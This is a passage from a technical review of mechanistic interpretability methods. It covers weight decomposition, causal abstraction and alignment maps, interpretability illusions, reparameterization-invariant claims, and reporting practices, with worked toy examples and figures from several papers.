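The same rule works against memorization. Suppose a division has one piece for each training input, which gives the right output for that input alone, and a remainder that corrects the sum. Every training output would be perfect with only the relevant piece switched on, but the pieces for other inputs would interfere if some of them were on too. Bushnaq and colleagues want this rule so that explanations can be combined. If one set of pieces explains the output on one input and another set explains the output on a second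 input, the two sets together should work for both.

### What the method found in a language model

VPD divided 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 pieces in use, of which about 205 were important at an average token. Running only the important pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the level it had reached after about 12% of its training, so the division leaves out a good deal of what the model learned.

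VPD did avoid some problems of transcoders. With up to eight times as much capacity, it still used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary. VPD was also less sensitive to how it was tested. Some transcoders were trained to preserve the model's output, with each taking the original model's activations as input. They raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested the same way, but by about 3 when each took the output of the replaced layers before it, whereas VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. These transcoders had evidently learned to work in the particular arrangement used in training, which is a reason to doubt that they describe the layers.

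The pieces also lead to a different explanation of attention. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, so someone studying heads would identify it as the mechanism. VPD instead yields a query piece and a key piece that span several heads and produce attention to recent tokens. Removing this query piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces hardly affected it.

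The requirement that unimportant pieces can be ablated in any combination holds only loosely in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal most changed the model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. The researchers argue that requiring perfect robustness would be too strict, because a search can exploit faint interference from parts that play almost no role. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations someone studying the model might realistically make, but that person must then decide which ablations are realistic.

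Ablation turns a piece of the weights down towards zero, so the method still has a baseline, but in weight space rather than activation space. The researcher also decides how heavily to penalize important pieces, what counts as a simple piece, and how to group pieces that belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of simplicity and aren't confident that their choice is the best one.

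The method also gives different results when repeated with different seeds. The directions that pieces write along had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with their best matches in another run, and the directions they read averaged 0.52. Per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81. Nelson and colleagues argue that two different candidate mechanisms can't both be correct, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful divisions.

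A small case supports the second view. Suppose a matrix copies two entries unchanged, and every input uses both. One division has a piece for each entry, and another has a piece for each of two directions at 45 degrees to the entries' axes. In both divisions, the pieces add up to the original matrix, and every input needs two of them. If the two pieces count as one group, the divisions are identical. But in the language model, comparing groups instead of single pieces raised the similarity between runs only from 0.28 to 0.32. The grouping may have been poor, since the team hadn't tuned it carefully, or the runs may have differed in more than the choice of directions within a group.

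## Several algorithms matched to the same small network

To explain a behavior, a researcher has to identify the parts of the network that matter for it, then work out which algorithm those parts carry out and where each step happens. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests rule out all but one explanation.

They distinguish two orders of search. In the first, "where-then-what", a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behavior and then interprets its parts. The circuit passes if it gives the same answers as the full model. An interpretation passes if it is consistent, meaning each neuron's label follows from the labels of the neurons that feed into it. In the second, "what-then-where", the researcher starts with a candidate algorithm, looks for places in the network that hold its intermediate results, and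 tests the match using causal abstraction.

### Matching interventions

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of its intermediate results has the same effect on the answer as making the corresponding change inside the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from animal psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both don't. If each object is a 0 or a 1, one algorithm is

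B₁ = (x₁ equals x₂), B₂ = (x₃ equals x₄), answer = (B₁ equals B₂)

A small network can do the same with four hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄. The later layers compute ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)), where 0 means "yes" and any positive value means "no". Under the proposed match, h₁ and h₂ together hold B₁, which is true when they are equal.

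On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm returns "no". The network has p = 0 and q = 1, and outputs 0.01, which also means "no". Suppose we replace B₁ with its value on an input that starts with (1, 0). B₁ becomes false, both pairs count as mismatched, and the algorithm returns "yes". The corresponding change in the network sets h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0, which makes p and q both 1. The output falls to 0, so the two interventions agree.

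Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and the network agree. Four binary inputs give 16 × 16 = 256 swaps to check for each variable. A perfect score is much stronger evidence than matching answers, because the swaps also test the intermediate steps.

### Counting every explanation of XOR

To find out whether these tests identify a single explanation, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the XOR of two binary inputs. They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that made no errors. For each of these circuits, they worked layer by layer, listing every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit each neuron's activations.

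The paper reports 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The reverse search, which started from algorithms and looked for them in the network, tested only two candidates, and both had perfect interchange accuracy. Together the two algorithms had 159 possible locations in the network, even after redundant ones were discarded.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location for one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Méloux and colleagues also varied the training:

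| Change | Effect on the number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Train on several logic gates at once | Fewer, up to four gates, then no clear change |
| Train to a much lower error | Slightly fewer algorithms, same number of locations for each |
| Add noise to the inputs | About half as many circuits, but seven times as many interpretations of each |

A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

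Some of these numbers depend more on the counting rules than on the networks. For a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Two of them differ only in whether they describe one neuron as computing "P or Q" or just "P", where P means "the inputs are not both 1" and Q means "neither input is 1". Whenever Q is true, P is also true, so the two labels agree on every input. If we count interpretations that agree on every input as one, the 24 become six.

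The remaining six differ because every hidden neuron in this circuit has three activation levels, for zero, one or two inputs equal to 1, but the study allowed each neuron only two labels. The same neuron computes "not both" or "exactly one" depending on where the cutoff goes. All six are coarse versions of a single three-level description.

The algorithm-first results for this network contain similar duplicates. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched the network. Two of these, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", express the same condition and use the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped. Each also has two possible locations, because either of two neurons can represent "at least one". Méloux and colleagues count different locations as incompatible explanations, but a network can hold the same information in two places.

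These duplicates make the totals a poor measure of real disagreement, but the explanation still isn't unique, since the second network had 59 perfect circuits. Some of them probably contain others plus a few harmless connections, and the tests provide no basis for choosing among the 59.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues accept that several explanations of a network can serve equally well if the purpose is to predict or control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

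The paper argues that choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to work for those who want a single one, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different account. It suggests stricter tests instead, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any component out. It acknowledges that large language models may behave differently from the small networks it studies, but argues that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should have to show that it does.

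### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

In the hand-built network, two neurons carried only B₁. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Researchers therefore look for a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains φ, normally a rotation, so that the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's.

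The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps between real inputs and has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
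- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations produce each possible answer, with no ties.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof turns φ into a lookup table. Because different inputs have different activations, φ can give each input its own number in every coordinate. There are enough real numbers for this because there are only countably many inputs. A single coordinate then identifies the input, so it determines the value of any variable in any algorithm.

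Suppose the coordinate for B₁ comes from input 7 and the other coordinates come from input 12. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so we can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The right answer is what the algorithm outputs when it runs on input 12 with B₁ set to its value from input 7. If that answer is "yes", φ⁻¹ returns some unused activations that make the network output "yes". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them to give each combination its own.

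The match is perfect, but all the information about the algorithm's steps is in φ. The network only has to tell inputs apart and be able to produce each answer.

### Matching networks that cannot do the task

A lookup table that exists in theory might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of increasing complexity. They first used a small network that solves the task involving two pairs of objects. When the maps were rotations, interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer holds the intermediate results there in a simple form. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even on a network with random weights.

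They then tried the "Mary and John" task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm determines which of the two names the sentence repeats, then outputs the other. Only the two largest models learn this task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights. These models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the maps had evidently learned to do the task themselves.

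Two results make the problem less severe. One candidate algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable, stayed at about 50% interchange accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not powerful enough for it. More importantly, interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. A map that had found the model's own way of representing the repeated name should have worked for new names too.

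### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam and John Searle pointed out that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger version of that argument and mostly accept its conclusion. In their view, a network implements any algorithm that some map can align with it, because the map allows exact control of the network in the algorithm's terms. But a true claim that a network implements an algorithm can still be a poor explanation.

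They illustrate this with a system that computes B₁ but never uses it, and outputs a final answer D computed directly from all four objects. We can still define B₂ as (B₁ equals D), which always gives the correct value, and so describe the system as following the two-step algorithm. But to set B₁ to false in this description, an experimenter has to replace the rule for D with one that checks whether x₃ and x₄ differ, which adds the missing step to the system before testing for it.

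Geiger and colleagues would decide between such descriptions by how well they predict new behavior. A child who uses the two-step algorithm to solve the task with shapes and faces, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. We would have no reason to expect this of a child who uses the one-step system. The experiment with new names is a similar test, and the learned maps failed it.

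Their reply does understate how easily the maps fit. They say the required interventions are so hard to find that even multilayer nonlinear maps could not learn them. That is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but the maps did almost perfectly on the others.

### The case for linear maps

Restricting φ to linear functions blocks the proof, because a linear map can't store a separate answer for each combination of inputs. The restriction also makes sense because the next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily use information that a linear map can extract. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while accuracy with the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start.

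Restricting the maps to linear ones still assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores nonlinearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the type of map case by case, and using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage.

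These experiments used rotations, one kind of linear map, which suit a residual stream with RMSNorm. But an exact rewriting can also stretch the values inside an attention head, so a search limited to rotations there could succeed on one version of a model and fail on an equivalent one.

### A direction that steers the output without carrying the signal

Even a linear search can find a direction that the intact network doesn't use in the way the intervention suggests. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden neurons:

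(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), output = −2h₂ + h₃

The signal passes through the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x = 5. To patch a direction v of length 1, we replace only the activations' component along v:

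patched h = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h′ comes from the other run.

| What we patch | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the direction in the last row appears to work as well as patching the third neuron, although that direction combines the disconnected neuron with the dormant one. The disconnected neuron's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the dormant neuron, which changes the output.

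Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first in a "Mary and John" sentence, once in the MLP of layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then split each direction into a part that affects the next step and a part that doesn't. The next step was the output matrix for the MLP, and the query matrices of the Name Mover heads for the residual stream. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's output. A value above 100% means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

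| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that the next step ignores | 0% | 13.9% |

The residual-stream direction still works when its ignored part is removed, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the model's original preference. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the MLP direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

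They expect the problem to be common. An MLP in GPT-2 has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activation space have no effect on its output. Information that the residual stream carries past the MLP also enters it and can leave traces in those dimensions. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where all the information has to pass, and checking a direction's role by means other than its effect on the output.

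In GPT-2 XL, the same kind of patch could change a recalled fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, while patching the whole MLP layer did almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues proved that a small permanent edit to the layer's weights can reproduce the patch's effect on the layer's output. Being able to edit a fact in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the model stores it there.

### Whether this is an illusion

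Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger is also an author of the Makelov paper. They see these directions as reflecting how networks spread information over many neurons. Activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good direction can have an ignored component.

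Their main example is the third neuron of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they patched only the part of this neuron's direction that affects the output, the output was 1.8 instead of 5. The third neuron would also be an illusion by the test that Makelov and colleagues used on GPT-2.

The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving that part at its original length of about 0.45. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length gives an output of exactly 5. But the test still can't distinguish the two candidates, because the direction that combines the first two neurons also gives 5 after rescaling (and 2.6 without). The toy network's output depends on only one direction, and the part that affects it is the same for both candidates. The test is more informative in GPT-2 because its MLP writes to hundreds of dimensions.

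Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed which of the two names the model preferred in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction and often about 85% in their own studies. They would call this a failed search rather than a misleading success. That is a fair objection to calling the direction a convincing explanation, but it doesn't explain why one direction within the MLP has so much more effect than the whole MLP, which is the more informative comparison.

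The same comparison works in the toy network. Patching one direction within the first two neurons has an effect, but patching both neurons together does not. Patching the third neuron gives an output of 5, whether or not other neurons are patched with it.

Wu and colleagues also observe that the toy network can be read as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. A rotation shows how. Let a = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ + h₂)/√2. The hidden layer has no activation function, so rewriting the network in terms of a, b and h₃ is exact:

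output = √2·a − √2·b + h₃ = x − x + x

After the rotation, a is an ordinary neuron with a large effect on the output, and no single neuron is disconnected or dormant any longer. But patching a and b together still has no effect, because their contributions cancel on every input. Patching a alone changes the output only by breaking that cancellation. That effect is enough for someone who wants to steer the network, but someone explaining how the intact network copies x needs only h₃.

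## Making interpretability claims that survive a change of description

Some claims about a model depend on how its weights happen to be written down. Others depend on a comparison that the researcher chose. Here are eight common kinds of claim and what can change them:

| Claim | What can change it | What leaves it the same |
|---|---|---|
| This weight matrix is large | Folding in normalization scales; rescaling paired weights | Rotating the residual stream |
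| This head has the largest weight gradient | Rescaling queries against keys, or values against outputs | Rotating the residual stream |
| This coordinate stores the evidence | Rotating the residual stream | Rescaling inside heads |
| These two vectors have a high cosine | Centring; stretching, where the architecture allows it | Rotating both vectors |
| This head attends to "Mary" | Inferring the pattern from the head's output on a long text | Folding, rescaling and rotating |
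| This head adds 2 to a logit difference | Freezing or recomputing the normalization factor; moving value biases | Centring the unembedding |
| Removing this head does the most damage | The replacement value and the prompts; moving value biases, under zero ablation | Rescaling inside heads; rotating |
| This feature means "country name" | Random seed, dictionary size, sparsity penalty | Rotating the activations and the dictionary together |

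Rewriting the weights is a good test for claims about norms, gradients, coordinates and cosines. It doesn't help a researcher choose which replacement value to use in an ablation or which random seed to trust, because researchers still have to make those choices even when they all use the same weights.

### Claims about weights and coordinates

One way to make a claim about weights hold across equivalent descriptions is to state it in terms of an invariant, such as the product W_QᵀW_K instead of the query matrix alone. Two researchers with different but equivalent versions of the model then get the same result. But an invariant can still explain nothing about how the model works, as with vocabulary size, which stays the same under all the rewritings in the table.

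Another way is to agree on a canonical form, as users of TransformerLens do when they all fold their models in the same way. This makes results reproducible, but a different convention can reverse them. Suppose a network computes 6·ReLU(x) + ReLU(y), with x = 1 and y = 3. Under a convention that makes each neuron's input and output weights equal, the neurons' gradient scores are 3.46 and 4.24, so the second neuron ranks higher. Setting every input weight to 1 instead gives scores of 6.08 and 4.24, so the first ranks higher, though neither ranking is more correct.

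A researcher can also rewrite the model in an exactly equivalent form and check whether the conclusion still holds, as Kim did with gradient rankings. In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) requires any statistic meant to describe the model's function to have the same value after every change of coordinates that the architecture allows.

Karasan applied the requirement to parallel analysis, a method for counting the important directions in a set of activations. It shuffles each coordinate's values among the tokens, which breaks the correlations between coordinates, and counts the directions whose variance is larger than in the shuffled data. Suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. The variance is 9 along the direction (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Shuffling leaves a variance of about 5 in every direction,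 so the method counts one direction. If we rotate the data by 45 degrees, the coordinates have variances of 9 and 1 and no correlation. Shuffling now barely changes the variance in any direction, so the method counts none, even though the rotation didn't change the shape of the data.

In five language models, Karasan used the method to decide whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence for an answer. Rotations that left the models' outputs unchanged altered a median of 26% of these decisions. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles and no rotation altered none of 1,200 decisions. Scores that don't depend on rotation separated passages with the evidence from those without it about as well as the method did here.

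Repairing a method sometimes means giving up a property people liked. Karasan proves that no procedure that builds its reference from the data alone can keep each coordinate's distribution, remove the correlations, and rotate with the data. In the example, the reference would need variances of 5 and 5 in the original coordinates but 9 and 1 in the rotated ones. An uncorrelated cloud with variances of 5 and 5 has a variance of 5 in every direction, so rotating it can't produce 9 and 1.

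Passing such a test doesn't make a claim true. For example, a ranking of layers by their position in the network would always pass, even if it were presented as a ranking by importance. The rewritings also have to preserve the function the model computes, so for a LayerNorm model Karasan uses only rotations that leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) in place.

### Claims that depend on a choice

When a baseline is unavoidable, the researcher can at least state it. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as canonical. Otherwise the method is working as it should, because a different comparison should give a different answer. This is mostly right, but a clearly stated baseline can still be wrong for the question, as when someone uses zero ablation to study what a head does with the text.

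When several settings are defensible, researchers can report results for all of them. Mahale would accept a claim only if it held under a large enough share of the settings. For circuit searches, Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in at least two runs. This reduces noise but can discard something the model needs. Suppose a behavior requires any one of three interchangeable connections, and each search returns one of them at random. Three searches will return three different connections 22% of the time, in which case the rule keeps none of them.

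A more modest option is to claim only that the explanation belongs to an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, ask researchers to state this class, the quantity they want to know, and the interventions that would measure it. The class depends on the available tests. For example, two iron filings, one of them magnetized, look and weigh the same, but a test with a magnet can distinguish them.

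How small the class has to be depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may only require finding the right subspace, while editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements within it. But a class can be too large to be useful. If it includes both a two-step and a one-step account of the same computation, we learn little about the mechanism from knowing that one of them is right.

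Published claims are often less careful. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed. Typically, a patching experiment shows that a circuit affects a behavior, and the paper then describes it as *the* circuit for that behavior.

### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Some researchers would rather start from a general definition. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, call a model interpretable for a particular user if it meets four conditions:

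- Inference equivariance: the user can predict the model's outputs after translating its inputs into familiar terms.
- Information invariance: the model can work from a summary that keeps only what the task needs.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's concepts mean the same to the user.
- Structural invariance: the model combines them by rules of a kind the user can reason with.

A student who can only reason with weighted sums can't simulate a model that computes XOR, but a researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can, because XOR equals x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The model is therefore interpretable only to the researcher.

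These symmetries mainly concern the fit between a model and a user, rather than ways of rewriting weights. The networks 2·ReLU(3x) and 6·ReLU(x) are equally easy to predict, so the first condition gives no reason to prefer either. The definition is also strict enough that Barbiero and colleagues exclude decision trees that work on single pixels, and sparse autoencoders whose concepts feed into an arbitrary network. GPT-2 would presumably fail too, so the definition is little help in choosing between two accounts of GPT-2.

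Joshi and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't explain how breaking a symmetry leads to particular failures of existing methods. They also object that, by favoring structure that suits people, it may lead researchers to overlook structure that matters to how the model works. However, they summarize the proposal as a rule that an explanation shouldn't depend on which of several equivalent internal descriptions the researcher uses, which is closer to Karasan's requirement than to the four conditions. The second objection applies more strongly to the four conditions, since they require the model's concepts to match the user's.

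A follow-up, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026), partly answers the first objection. It reduces the conditions to three and defines a measure of how badly a model violates each one. Developers can penalize violations during training or build the conditions into the architecture. One condition concerns the meaning of concepts. For example, if enlarging an apple in a picture raises the user's score for "size", it must also raise the model's score. The amount of the increase doesn't matter, so rescaling the model's score doesn't violate the condition.

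The follow-up reports that language models built this way match equivalent opaque ones, and concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. But the definition still depends on the user. The paper compares changing the assumptions about the user to changing Euclid's postulates, which gives a different but consistent geometry.

### Choosing the shortest description

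Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, object that strict symmetries are difficult to apply to existing models, which may not satisfy them. They prefer a graded measure based on description length:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model

A short explanation that is very inaccurate needs long corrections. Because researchers have the complete model and can measure an explanation's errors, Gauderis and colleagues limit those errors and look for the shortest explanation within the limit. They also want the explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct each part of the model it covers.

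This works well for the two neurons with output weights 100 and −94, since a single neuron with a weight of 6 is shorter in any ordinary code. The XOR example from the section on transcoders is harder. The original model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, using five ReLU units with 17 weights and biases. The one-step formula uses four ReLU units with 20 weights and biases, plus the weights that sum their outputs. The one-step formula is therefore shorter if the code measures length by the number of units, but the two-step account is shorter if it counts weights and biases.

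Requiring the explanation to reconstruct each part would rule out the one-step formula under either code, because the formula does not contain the intermediate values e, f, g and h. But Gauderis and colleagues relax a related condition in practice. When they restructure a model, they limit only the error in its overall output, and the one-step formula would meet that limit because it makes no errors on the 16 inputs. So the requirement to reconstruct each part, rather than the preference for short descriptions, protects the correct account here.

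A simplicity criterion largely moves the choice between descriptions into the choice of coding language. In this framework, a description with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. Gauderis and colleagues recommend giving higher probabilities to forms that the researcher expects to be interpretable, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that if the code ranks models in the same order as their interpretability, compressing a model can't make the explanation worse by their measure. But the researcher needs to know that order already to choose the code. Bushnaq and colleagues had a similar problem when they divided up a model's weights.

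Moving the choice into a code does help, because the researcher can publish the code before looking at the results, and others can try a different one. If the code is a general-purpose language, there is also a limit to how much the choice can matter, because a translator between two such languages has a fixed length. If the translators take 1,000 bits, switching languages can't reverse the order of two explanations that differ by 10,000 bits, though it might if they differ by 30. This guarantee doesn't cover the XOR example, because a code that only counts units or weights is much narrower than a general-purpose language.

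### Building models with less freedom

Developers can also train models that have fewer equivalent descriptions. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This sparsity singles out a set of axes, because a rotation generally makes the zero weights nonzero. But rescaling keeps every zero, so the raw gradients of queries and keys remain as arbitrary as before.

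On 20 simple coding tasks, the smallest circuits that reached a given loss were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and a second distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections that these parts have with the rest of the network.

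Another circuit determines whether a list in the code is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If that account is right, a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Gao and colleagues tested this, and the model failed as predicted. Ordinary models of similar ability failed too. These failures are better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because the researchers hadn't used them to find the circuit.

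Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best models. At a fixed size, more sparsity made the circuits smaller but the models less capable. Larger models had smaller circuits and were more capable, but the team had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so this kind of interpretability, at least, still involves a trade-off with capability. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of work.

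A sparse model also doesn't directly explain an ordinary one. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. Used this way, the sparse model is an approximate substitute for the ordinary one, and a researcher has to check it for the same problems that a transcoder can have.

Silverstein and colleagues make a much smaller change, which adds an untrained bias b to each head's queries:

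score = (q + b) · k = q · k + b · k

Rotating q and k together leaves q · k unchanged but generally changes b · k, so most such rotations no longer give an equivalent model. The values get a similar bias. During training, the biases vary from batch to batch around an average. The term b · k is also easy to interpret, since it multiplies a token's attention weight, before softmax normalizes it, by e^(b·k). If b · k is 2, the factor is about 7.4 for every query. Researchers can therefore see which kinds of token a head generally favors.

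Silverstein and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, using four optimizers. Energy Conserving Descent, an optimizer that needs less memory than Adam but had done poorly on transformers, became competitive with SOAP. The method requires training a new model, and they leave tests at other sizes to future work. Most rotations also still don't change the scores. In a head with 64 entries, 1,953 of the 2,016 independent rotations leave a fixed b in place, and the method doesn't rule these out. Nor does it restrict the coordinates of the residual stream.

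### What to report

Most researchers work with existing models, so they have to document their choices. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that assign credit to input features. They exclude mechanistic interpretability from their survey, so the last column adapts each item to attention heads.

| Item | What to report | For an attention head |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training context and output | Which weights, folded or not; which logit or difference |
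| R2 | Features, grouping and display | Heads, neurons or edges; signed or absolute scores |
| R3 | Baseline | The replacement output and the prompts it comes from |
| R4 | What it means for a feature to be absent | Whether later layers react and the normalization factor changes |
| R5 | Path or sampling method | Noising or denoising; one head at a time or several |
| R6 | Axioms that the method satisfies | Which rewritings leave the result unchanged; whether credits add up |
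| R7 | Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Gradient estimate or full ablation; number of prompts |
| R8 | Sanity checks | The same analysis on a model with random weights |
| R9 | Faithfulness and stability | Effects on new prompts; variation between samples |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Backup heads, interchangeable connections |

The report can be short. Sarpong and Commey fill in the list for a credit-risk model in one paragraph. They name the 14 input columns and the 1,000 reference samples, and acknowledge that the method understates the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio because the two columns have a correlation of 0.71.

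The original list doesn't cover whether someone has rewritten the weights. Many input attribution methods work without that information, but for claims about heads it belongs in the first item.

### Auditing a claim about one head

Suppose a researcher studies sentences that should end in "Mary" and not "John", and concludes that "head 7 is the main cause of the correct answer" because head 7 has the largest gradient score and setting its output to zero reduces performance the most. The numbers in this example are invented and leave out changes in the final normalization factor.

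The first step is to replace "main cause", which can't be measured, with a comparison. The model puts "Mary" 4.0 logits above "John" on average. The researcher could claim that replacing head 7's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names reduces this lead more than doing the same to any other head.

The next step is to list the rewritings that the claim should survive. Rescaling the weights inside a head, rotating the residual stream, folding the normalization scales and moving the value biases all leave the model's predictions unchanged, so none of them should change which head comes first. Neither should splitting one head into two with the same attention pattern. The researcher then compares head 7 with its closest rival, head 2:

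| Test | Head 7 | Head 2 | Is head 7 first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 2.83 | 1.41 | Yes |
| Gradient score after rescaling head 2 | 2.83 | 3.02 | No |
| Loss of lead, zero ablation | 3.0 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Zero ablation after moving the value biases | 2.0 | 2.2 | No |
| Loss of lead, average ablation | 1.8 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Average ablation after rescaling, rotating, folding or moving biases | 1.8 | 1.5 | Yes |
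| Average ablation after splitting head 7 in half | 0.9 each | 1.5 | No |

Both pieces of the original evidence fail, because the gradient ranking depends on an arbitrary scale and the zero-ablation ranking depends on the value biases, which add 1.0 to the lead through head 7 and subtract 1.0 through head 2. Average ablation avoids both problems, but it fails when head 7 is split, because each half has a smaller effect than head 2. The researcher can fix this by merging heads that have the same query–key product before ranking them, which restores the figure of 1.8.

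Rewriting the model in an equivalent form cannot test the choice of baseline, so the researcher tries another baseline. Replacing each head's output with its output on a matched sentence that should end in "John" reduces the lead by 3.2 for head 7 and by 2.6 for head 2. The heads rank in the same order as before, but the effect sizes differ. The researcher also repeats the average ablation on ten sentence templates, and head 7 ranks first in eight of them.

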